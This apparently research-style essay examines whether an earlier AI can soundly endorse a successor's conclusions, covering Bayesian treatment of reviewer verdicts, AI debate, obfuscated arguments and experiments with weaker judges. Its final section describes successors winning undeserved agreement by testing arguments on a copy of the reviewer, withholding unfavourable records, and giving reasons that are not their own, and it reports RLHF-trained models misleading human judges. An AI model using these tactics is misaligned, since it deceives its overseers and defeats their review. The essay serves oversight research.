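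Dorst and colleagues suggest instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions rather than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure. They also distinguish deferring on every question from deferring on only some. A person may trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. A predecessor could similarly trust its successor's arithmetic in the 100-unit example without trusting its idea of a fair share. The account covers only the expert's probabilities, but a developer who lets a successor make decisions also relies on the successor's goals.

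### Parfit's nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the later self's values are the problem. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He holds socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, revocable only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent, even if he later asks her to give it.

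The older nobleman might be sober, well informed and careful with evidence, and he might predict the effects of giving away the land better than the young man could. If he now wants to keep it because he likes being rich, Briggs's correction doesn't help, because it adjusts a credence for expected error and he may have no false beliefs. Pierino also won't be mistaken about blocks and marbles when his preferences reverse. Ulysses is a mixed case because the song changes both what he wants and what he believes about the rocks.

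The older man could also have a reason that his younger self would have accepted. Suppose he has discovered that the document leaves the peasants with debts that will ruin them, and he wants to revoke it so that he can give them the land free of debt. The promise requires his wife to refuse anyway, so it protects the peasants from his greed but also prevents him from using what he has learned to help them. A promise modelled on an endorsement test would ask her to consent only if the young man would have agreed after hearing the reasons. She would then need to recognise when a greedy husband had invented a story about debts, without rejecting a true story merely because a greedy husband might tell it.

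### The verdict as a diagnostic test

A doctor interprets a test result by asking how often the test is positive in sick people and in healthy people. A developer can treat the reviewer's verdict in the same way. Let *p* be the probability, before the review, that the successor's conclusion is an advance. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewer endorses an advance, and *b* the chance that it endorses drift. For simplicity, assume that every conclusion is one or the other (plain mistakes can be counted with drift) and that the reviewer always either endorses or refuses. By Bayes's theorem:

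P(advance | endorsed) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

P(advance | refused) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

This is the same reasoning as in Persi's case. He has a 95% chance of convincing you of heads if the coin lands heads, and a 5% chance if it lands tails. With *p* = 0.5, the formula again gives 0.95.

If 70 of 100 conclusions are advances and the other 30 are drift, *p* is 0.7. A good reviewer with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1 endorses 56 of the advances and 3 of the cases of drift. Advances therefore make up 56 of the 59 conclusions it endorses (94.9%) and 14 of the 41 it refuses (34.1%). The table compares this reviewer with others at the same *p*. All the rates are invented.

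| Reviewer | *a* | *b* | Chance of an advance after endorsement | Chance of an advance after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at telling the two apart | 0.8 | 0.1 | 94.9% | 34.1% |
| Open to persuasion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 75.7% | 53.8% |
| Rejects nearly everything | 0.2 | 0.1 | 82.4% | 67.5% |
| Equally likely to endorse either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If a persuasive successor raises *b* from 0.1 to 0.6, the reviewer endorses just as many advances as before, but its endorsement raises the probability that a conclusion is an advance by less than six percentage points. A strict reviewer's approval is not always strong evidence either. The reviewer that rejects nearly everything endorses only 17 of the 100 conclusions, but it is just twice as likely to endorse an advance as drift, whereas the good reviewer is eight times as likely. Its refusals provide almost no evidence, because it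 would probably have refused anyway. A reviewer may become like this if it cannot follow advanced arguments or distrusts anything unfamiliar.

The result also depends on *p*, which the developer has to estimate from other evidence, such as how it trained the successor. If only one conclusion in ten were an advance, a conclusion endorsed by the good reviewer would have a 47% chance of being one. A developer that knows the reviewer's error rates but can't estimate *p* therefore can't say how likely an endorsed conclusion is to be sound. How high that probability should be before anyone acts on the conclusion depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

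Adding "no verdict" as a result can make the test more informative. Suppose the good reviewer still endorses 56 advances and 3 cases of drift. Of the remaining conclusions, it refuses 2 advances and 18 cases of drift, and gives no verdict on 12 advances and 9 cases of drift. Advances then make up 10% of the conclusions it refuses and 57% of those on which it gives no verdict. A developer who recorded both results as refusals would see only the combined figure of 34.1%.

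These rates are averages over many kinds of conclusion, which can hide a serious weakness. A predecessor might catch nearly all of its successor's new errors but accept every error the successor inherited from it. Where inherited errors are the only risk, it might endorse good and bad conclusions equally often, as in the last row of the table. Asking more copies of the predecessor would add little, because they would probably share the error.

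### When no independent fact may exist

So far, the reviewer's accuracy has meant how often its verdict matches the facts. That is clear enough when a reviewer checks whether 0.8 × 60 is 48, but less clear for decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational. Suppose a proposer offers a responder 40 of the 100 units. One theorist holds that the responder should take the 40 because the offer has already been made. Another favours updatelessness and would refuse the offer if the best policy at the outset required it. They may agree on every payoff, every prediction about the proposer, and even which kind of agent ends up with more, and still disagree about whether that settles what is rational.

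If no independent fact settles a philosophical question, an AI's skill at checkable tasks does not guarantee that it will reason about the question as we would want. DiGiovanni's dialogue, in which two capable AIs get stuck on the meaning of "idealise", illustrates the problem. A developer cannot train an AI to answer such questions correctly by rewarding accuracy, because there are no agreed answers to reward. The first AI that people trust with them will therefore start from whatever attitudes its training happened to give it. Those attitudes will affect which arguments it finds convincing and how it shapes its successors, which will shape later systems in turn. If different starting attitudes don't eventually lead to the same answers, the choice of the first trusted AI will do much to decide the outcome, even if people meant to leave philosophy to later systems.

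The argument depends on the claim that different starting points lead to different places. Redwood Research hopes for a basin in which each generation corrects the faults of the last, which is a reason to doubt this claim. But correcting a fault requires a standard for recognising it, and in philosophy each generation may inherit that standard from the last. An AI that starts out trusting simple principles over intuitions about particular cases may see every further step in that direction as progress.

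In an endorsement test, a predecessor will tend to approve of a successor that shares its attitudes, whether those attitudes are wise or accidental. Its agreement is therefore good evidence that the successor has kept those attitudes, but poor evidence that they were worth keeping.

### Evidence and authority

An endorsement can be evidence that a conclusion is right, and it can also make it legitimate for the successor to act on that conclusion. The consent of the nobleman's wife has legal authority. Unless she consents to revoking the document, it stands, even if revoking it would be better for everyone. If she does consent, the older man can keep the land even if she judged badly. Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving an expert power of attorney, but in their account the reason to defer is that the expert's opinions should lead to better decisions. A real power of attorney can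 be valid even if the person who holds it has poor judgement.

If there is an independent fact about whether a conclusion is right, a developer can use the formula directly. The endorsement is then one piece of evidence, and a developer with better evidence may overrule it. For example, the chance of an advance is 34.1% after the good reviewer refuses, so a developer might still try the conclusion if doing so took few resources and could be undone.

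The formula can also make sense without an independent fact about which decision theory is right. An advance only has to be better by the predecessor's own deeper standards, and there may be a fact about what those standards imply. A result of 94.9% would then mean that the conclusion very probably fits those standards, but it wouldn't show whether anyone should share them. This interpretation also fails if equally reasonable ways of educating the predecessor lead it to opposite verdicts, because *p* is then not the probability of anything definite, and multiplying it by *a* produces a number with no clear meaning.

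If the successor needs its predecessor's agreement as permission, the predecessor's verdict matters however little weight the formula gives it as evidence. A refusal from the reviewer that rejects nearly everything lowers the probability of an advance only from 70% to 67.5%, but it stops the successor completely if that reviewer is entitled to refuse. The persuadable reviewer's endorsement is still weak evidence for the conclusion, but it may give no permission at all if the successor obtained it by manipulation, just as a signature obtained by fraud may not bind the person who signed.

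A developer who treats endorsement as permission can still use the formula for a narrower purpose, to estimate the probability that an endorsement represents informed consent. Let *p* be the probability that the predecessor would agree if it properly understood the proposal and nobody had misled it. Let *a* be the probability that it actually agrees if it would agree under those conditions, and *b* the probability that it actually agrees if it would not. The result does not settle whether the predecessor was entitled to give that consent.

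That entitlement is hard to justify for an AI predecessor. The young nobleman could at least claim that the land would be his. An AI whose attitudes came partly from accidents of training has no obvious right to make later systems share them, and having existed first does not give it one. The human overseers have a better claim, since they built both systems and people will have to live with the results. If they authorise a predecessor to decide for them, its consent can cover only the questions they meant to leave to it. They might let it decide whether the successor should accept an offer of 40 with a probability of 80%, but decide for themselves whether the successor may bind itself permanently to a theory of rational choice.

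## How a weaker reviewer examines a stronger reasoner's argument

A reviewer's verdict is informative only if the reviewer can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, even when they come from a system that reasons better than it does. Researchers study this problem as scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for their supervisors to judge unaided. A developer could combine several of their techniques into a review in which the reviewer splits the successor's argument into claims, sorts them by how it can check them, questions the successor, hears from a critic, and records a verdict with its reasons.

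### Reviewing the 100-unit policy

Suppose the successor submits the conclusion "when offered 40 of the 100 units, accept with probability 80%" with a written argument for it. The reviewer reads the argument and lists everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow.

| Claim | Kind | How the reviewer deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| At 80% acceptance, an offer of 40 brings the proposer 48 units, less than a fair offer would | Checkable | Multiplies 0.8 by 60 |
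| The policy beats both simpler policies if fewer than about 86% of proposers sincerely think 40 is fair | Checkable | Repeats the calculation |
| Fewer than 86% of proposers do think so | Checkable with help | Asks for records of past offers |
| The other proposers can foresee the responder's policy | Checkable with help | Asks what they know about the responder |
| A fair split is 50 each | Judgement | Compares it with its own standards |
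| The responder should refuse one such offer in five, although it could still take the 40 | Judgement | Compares it with its own standards |

The figure of 86% comes from a simple model. Sincere proposers always offer 40, and the rest offer whatever earns them most. A responder who accepts everything gets 40 from the sincere proposers and almost nothing from the calculating ones. Under the 80% policy, it gets an average of 32 from the sincere proposers and 50 from the calculating ones. With equal numbers of each, the policy earns 41 units per meeting, compared with 20 for accepting everything and 25 for refusing every unfair offer. Accepting everything is better only if more than 50/58 of proposers, or about 86%, are sincere. A reviewer can check these calculations by hand, but it can't work out by reasoning alone how many proposers are sincere.

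The sorting depends on the reviewer, and one unfamiliar with expected payoffs would need help with the first two claims as well.

Next, the reviewer questions the successor. It might start with the word "fair", because a successor could use the word in one sense early in its case and in another later. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on experiments with human debaters, proposes a remedy for this kind of ambiguity called cross-examination. The developer saves a copy of the system when it makes a statement. Later, the other side can question that copy, which doesn't know how the argument has developed since. Here the reviewer could ask a saved copy what split would be fair if the proposer had contributed 60 of the 100 units. If the copy answers "60 to 40", then an offer of 40 from such a proposer is fair, and the responder should always accept it. The conclusion therefore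 needs the condition that both sides contributed equally, which the written case left out.

A critic, which should be about as capable as the successor, then attacks the claim it considers weakest. Disputing the multiplication would waste its time, but it might produce records suggesting that 90% of proposers are sincere, in which case accepting everything would bring in 36 units per meeting and the 80% policy only 33.8. The successor might reply that the proposers in those records knew nothing about the responder's policy, and that calculating proposers would pose as sincere if they could gain by it. The reviewer now has a narrow question about how the records were collected, which it may be able to answer without knowing any bargaining theory.

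If the records turn out to be unrepresentative and the reviewer accepts the conclusion, it should write down that it recalculated the first two claims, relied on named evidence for the next two, and shares the last two judgements only where contributions are equal. If the overseers later learn that the contributions were unequal, they will know the endorsement doesn't apply. A reviewer that cannot decide whether the responder should pass up 40 units should return no verdict and name that claim, so the overseers know which question they must settle. The reviewer should refuse to endorse the conclusion if a claim fails, as the first claim would have if the successor had recommended 90%.

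A reviewer can be fairly confident in each claim and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. If it is certain of the arithmetic and 90% confident in each of the other four claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only about 66% confident that all of them hold.

### AI debate

The critic's part in this review comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In that proposal, two AI systems receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

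Debate was intended mainly as a training method. A system that has learned to win debates honestly can later answer questions without debating. A developer running an endorsement test would instead hold the debate when a decision is due, possibly with a critic not trained for the role. Arguments about what trained debaters would do therefore apply only partly.

Debate can save the judge work because the debaters choose what to argue about. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If both debaters have picked their strongest points, the judge can choose between the trips by deciding whether the passport would arrive in time, without comparing beaches, temperatures and fares.

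Debate can save the judge a great deal of work. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. A judge who can test only one number at a time could not realistically check her total. But the rules of the debate can require her to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again points to a wrong count. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's only other task is to check in each round that the two counts add up to the count Bob disputed.

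Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A judge that can only check a proposed answer and its supporting evidence can solve problems in the class NP. With debate, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs on the simple questions it is asked. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to attain it.

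The assumption of perfect play caused the most trouble. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the need for an honest debater with practically unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest debater can win with a manageable number of steps even if its opponent uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument may be too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

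### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix one, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

The trick is easiest to see in logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false conclusion. She picks another statement that is about as likely to be true as false and that nobody can easily check. She then claims that the statement is true and that it implies her conclusion. One of these two claims must be false, but Bob can only guess which. Alice defends each claim in the same way, which gives her four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. If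 Bob has to challenge one, he will almost certainly pick a true one.

Suppose that a successor's case contains 1,000 claims, that a single false one would ruin it, and that the reviewer has time to check 20 at random. If the case is sound, all 20 will pass. If it contains one false claim, all 20 will still pass 98% of the time. A reviewer who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up 50.5% confident that the case is sound. Spot checks work much better on an argument that fails only if it contains many false claims. If a bad case contained 100 of them, 20 random checks would miss them all only about 12% of the time, and a clean result would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 89%.

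Barnes and Christiano doubt that a deceptive argument can generally be recognised by its style, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. An expert may find the way an argument is set up suspicious but be unable to explain why to a layperson, because the suspicion comes from having worked through many similar problems. In two of their honest physics arguments, the largest disagreement left at the end was between about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

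In an endorsement test, a critic's failure to find a flaw is sometimes weak evidence that the argument is sound. The developer needs to know whether the critic would probably have found a flaw if one existed. To estimate this, the developer can plant errors in similar arguments and count how many the critic catches. It can also ask the successor for an argument whose conclusion still holds if one claim in a thousand is false.

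### Making the critic estimate instead of search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the second remedy central to a newer form of debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her conclusion into claims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only estimates how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks he got wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claims that support the chosen one, until they reach a question simple enough for a human to judge. Alice earns points only if she identifies the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more for larger errors.

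If Bob can answer with probabilities, he can win even when nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false conclusion into ten claims and hides one falsehood among them. Bob says that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. On that estimate, the conclusion is certainly false. To beat him, Alice must pick a claim whose probability is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the falsehood is either. If she picks a true claim, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the falsehood again at the next level, it is off by about one point. Either way, she earns very little and Bob wins.

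But an estimator could say the same about a sound argument in which every claim is true and necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to stable arguments. Suppose each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are combined. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

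Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so a 25% error rate can overturn the conclusion with certainty, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs ten claims to be true at once, a 10% error rate can be enough, because each claim may be wrong on a different occasion, and ρ is 10. The difference grows with every level of the argument. Leaving aside constant factors, training on three-level arguments would need about 4³ = 64 debates to give a useful signal when ρ is 4, and 10³ = 1,000 when ρ is 10.

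Without stability, the protocol tends to reject sound arguments, but an honest estimator can still defeat false ones on average. An endorsement test would therefore produce more false rejections but not more false endorsements. A successor could often avoid a false rejection by giving several independent reasons for its conclusion. That would not work for the 80% policy as the table presents it, because the case for the policy fails if any of the six claims fails.

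The guarantee is also limited to averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that the judge will be right about a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but nobody can run the method that constructs it without already having the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training found something similar. The last step of every debate also relies on human judgement being right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. The main theorem in an early version of the paper had a mistake that came from the definition of stability. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

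### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first test of debate, Irving and colleagues showed two AI debaters an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, a simple image classifier, could not see. Each debater argued for a different digit and revealed one pixel at a time. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Unlike these debaters, who had more information than the judge and could not lie about the pixels, a successor would have an advantage over its reviewer mostly in reasoning and would be free to make false claims.

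In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested language models that debated questions about a passage hidden from the judge, and Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended such tests to mathematics, coding, logic and problems involving images. Both teams compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan's team found gains when the passage was hidden, while Kenton's found weak or no effects when the judge could see all the information. Some of the early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from judges weighing arguments better. Kenton's less encouraging results are more relevant to endorsement tests, because the reviewer in such a test normally sees the whole case.

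Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second instance of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge's accuracy, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and compared this score with the one under consultancy. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves.

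| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding the critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
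| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these differences or the models' general ability explain the results. They recommend that developers measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before relying on debate, which would also be sensible before an endorsement test.

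The pairing of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 is the closest of the five to an endorsement test, because an earlier model judges its successor's work. Although Opus 4.5 solved only 28.8% of the logic puzzles on its own, compared with 60.5% for Opus 4.6, it judged Opus 4.6's solutions much more accurately after hearing a critic.

Across the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed about the same, so the judges had become better at telling the two apart rather than just stricter. A single objection from the critic produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. Adding a critic to every review could therefore be practical for a developer.

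The critic can work with the reasoner instead of opposing it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative procedure did 6.3% better on average with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two sophisticated advocates. In an endorsement test, however, a critic that is another copy of the successor may have drifted in the same way. The two copies might then quickly agree on a bad conclusion, leaving the reviewer no dispute to investigate.

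In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo scores, the system for ranking chess players, to rate models on general ability and on skill at debating or judging. On a set of questions that often attract false answers, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. This suggests that a developer might gain more from a better reviewer than it loses to a more eloquent successor. On another set of questions, however, general ability made little difference to either role. The researchers also estimated how often oversight through debate would succeed if overseers could work up to a stronger model through a series of intermediate ones. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. The rate for debate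 fell as the gap widened. They assume that debaters oppose each other, and warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

Human reviewers may gain from debate where AI reviewers do not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgements from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Debate clearly helped, but guessing would have been right half the time, and many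 people still chose the false statement after reading both sides.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could have been due to chance. These judges had far less room to improve than the human ones. Carro and colleagues also tested panels. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved on their starting accuracy. When AI judges of the same kind discussed a question, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong switched to the right one. In diverse panels this pattern was reversed. A developer that consults several copies of a predecessor should therefore probably record their verdicts before they confer, and include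 some reviewers of a different kind.

### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments depend on an answer key. Researchers can measure a judge's 15.7-point improvement because they know which puzzle solutions are right. Elasky and colleagues suspect that a critic could also help with questions that are harder to verify, such as whether a proposed experiment has a hidden weakness, but they did not test this.

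The experimental evidence applies to some of the six claims in the 100-unit case more than to others. The two calculations resemble the programming problems, and the two factual claims resemble the questions that people judged in Carro's study. The experiments provide much less guidance on whether an equal split is fair, or whether the responder should refuse 40 units that it could still have. A critic can expose unstated conditions and inconsistencies in the successor's position on such matters, as the question about unequal contributions did. But two consistent positions may remain, and no experiment with an answer key can show that the reviewer chose well between them.

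Irving and colleagues already had doubts about such cases. They thought someone could easily believe that debate would work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions, on which people may not give up a mistaken intuition. They also pointed out that many judgements require weighing several kinds of evidence together, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary, but this works perfectly only if the considerations combine in a simple way, like numbers in a sum. It is unclear whether fairness, deterrence and the waste of 100 units combine like that.

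Strategy is a slightly easier case, because predictions can eventually be checked against events. A successor might predict that rivals will stop making low offers within a year, and a reviewer could check its record on similar predictions. But there may be no similar predictions for a choice that a developer makes once and can't undo. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. This is probably true of much strategic judgement, since it comes from experience of many cases. A successor could therefore be right, and have good grounds for its confidence, but be unable to give an argument that its reviewer can check.

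A developer can partly measure how well a reviewer follows philosophical reasoning. It can take arguments that careful readers consider valid, plant a fault in some of them, such as a shift in the meaning of "fair" halfway through, and count how often the reviewer finds it. It can also count how often the reviewer objects to the untouched versions. This test would not cover faults that its designers could not recognise themselves, and a more capable successor is more likely than anyone else to make mistakes of that kind.

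## How a successor can win agreement it does not deserve

A reviewer can check every claim it knows how to check and still endorse a bad conclusion, because the successor decides which arguments the reviewer sees. The successor can look for the version of an argument the reviewer will find most convincing, leave out evidence, or hide its real reasons. It can also sincerely believe a bad argument, which may be the hardest to catch.

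### Searching for the most convincing argument

An argument can convince a reviewer because it is sound or because it exploits a weakness in the reviewer's thinking. A successor that writes many arguments and submits the one most likely to succeed will find both kinds. To use invented figures, suppose a careful reviewer has a 50% chance of being convinced by each argument for a true conclusion and a 2% chance of being convinced by each argument for a false one. If these chances are independent and the successor can predict which arguments will work, then writing 100 arguments for a false conclusion gives it about an 87% chance of finding at least one that convinces the reviewer.

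| Arguments the successor can choose from | Chance that the reviewer endorses a true conclusion | Chance that it endorses a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18.3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 86.7% |

If true and false conclusions are equally common, 96% of the endorsed conclusions are true when the successor has one argument, but only 54% are true when it picks from 100. The reviewer is just as careful in both cases. A developer who had measured the reviewer's error rate on ordinary arguments would have found 2% and expected the same rate in the real review.

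The successor may be unusually good at predicting which arguments will persuade the predecessor. It may have read everything the predecessor wrote. If it can run a copy of the predecessor, it can also test arguments on the copy until one works, which human persuaders can't do because they have no exact copy of their audience.

Training can produce a similar search without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the "reward model") learns to imitate their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to approve plausible mistakes, the first model may learn to make its mistakes more plausible.

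In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked 45 people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The judges approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, although it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the two reading set-ups, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. A detection method that had almost perfectly recognised a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here.

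In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no story at all. When they corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups, and also used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen's figures show how strong that incentive is in ordinary practice.

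The faulty set-up still resembles some endorsement tests. The reward model had no access to what made an answer correct, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. A reviewer is in much the same position when it judges a question beyond its understanding, such as whether a theory of rational choice is correct. The successor still may not learn to mislead. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

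### Leaving things out

A successor can mislead a reviewer without stating anything false. *Strategic Argumentation*, a formal study of persuasion by selective disclosure, gives the example of a patient who doesn't know which factors matter in choosing a treatment. She relies on her doctor, who may earn more if she picks a particular option.

A successor could easily win undeserved agreement to the 80% policy for dividing 100 units by submitting only the evidence that favors it. The policy beats accepting every offer only if fewer than about 86% of proposers sincerely think that 40 is fair. Suppose the successor has 20 sets of records about past proposers, and in 15 of them the share of sincere proposers was above 86%. The successor submits only the other five. Every record is genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but the 15 omitted sets favor accepting every offer.

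A reviewer that knows about all 20 sets should be suspicious if it receives only five. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* describes the central puzzle of persuasion as why anyone listens to a speaker they know wants to change their mind. One answer is that the two share an interest, but developers run endorsement tests because they aren't sure of that. Another is that some messages are easier to send when the speaker has favourable information. A successor whose records all support its case can hand over all of them, so the reviewer can treat missing records as a bad sign. This works only if the reviewer knows what could be missing. A predecessor that has never considered that calculating proposers might pose as sincere won't ask for evidence about that possibility.

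### Giving reasons that are not its own

A successor may give a good argument that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Suppose an accident of training has made it inclined to refuse low offers in order to punish the people who make them. It expects the reviewer to reject punishment as a reason, so it presents the calculation about deterrence instead. The calculation is correct, and the reviewer is right to accept it. But the successor would have recommended refusals even if they deterred nobody, so it had no reason to look for situations in which deterrence fails. It may keep refusing offers in those situations after the review.

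A developer can test for this by changing a fact that the stated reason depends on. It could tell a fresh copy of the successor that the proposers don't know the responder's policy and never will. Refusing an offer would then deter nobody, so a successor reasoning from deterrence should recommend accepting 40 every time. If the copy still recommends refusing one offer in five and gives a new reason, the original recommendation probably wasn't based on deterrence. A successor that recognised the test could give the expected answer, so the developer would have to hide the question among ordinary bargaining problems.

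An AI's reasoning can also fail to support its conclusion even without a hidden motive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked AI systems to decide court cases and noticed that a model occasionally named one side the winner after seeming to argue against it.

### Mistakes that the reviewer shares

A civilisation might permanently commit itself to creating as much pleasure as possible by producing "hedonium", matter arranged to generate the most pleasure from given resources. One of its AIs could then discover an argument for a new design that seems twice as efficient but produces something other than pleasure. If the argument relies on a reasoning flaw that all its AIs share, every AI reviewer the civilisation could appoint might approve the change, even though nobody has lied.

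The civilisation could try to protect itself by committing to one design instead of to pleasure in general. But that design may have been poor from the start, and the same flaw could still mislead the AIs about how to produce more of it. More harshly, the civilisation could forbid nearly all AIs from doing anything that resembles philosophy. That would end moral progress, and it might slow technology too, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

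The civilisation could also repeat the review, but this helps only with errors that some reviewer would notice. Suppose that 5 of 100 flawed arguments exploit a weakness that every copy of the predecessor shares, and that each copy independently catches 90% of the other 95. One copy will miss 14 or 15 flawed arguments. If the developer requires three copies to endorse each argument, about five flawed ones will still get through, and a thousand copies would do no better. A reviewer with a different training history might catch some of those five. Human overseers might too, although they may share the weakness, since AI systems learn from human writing and may have acquired it that way.

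A hostile successor could deliberately exploit shared weaknesses while appearing to have an ordinary philosophical conversation. Suppose someone instructs an AI to talk with a man for months until he adopts a certain moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI never threatens him or tells him anything he could look up and find false. A thoughtful friend might write any of its messages, but the AI chooses each one to move him as far as possible towards the theory. The errors are small and philosophical, so he and his own AI assistant may both be unable to identify them.

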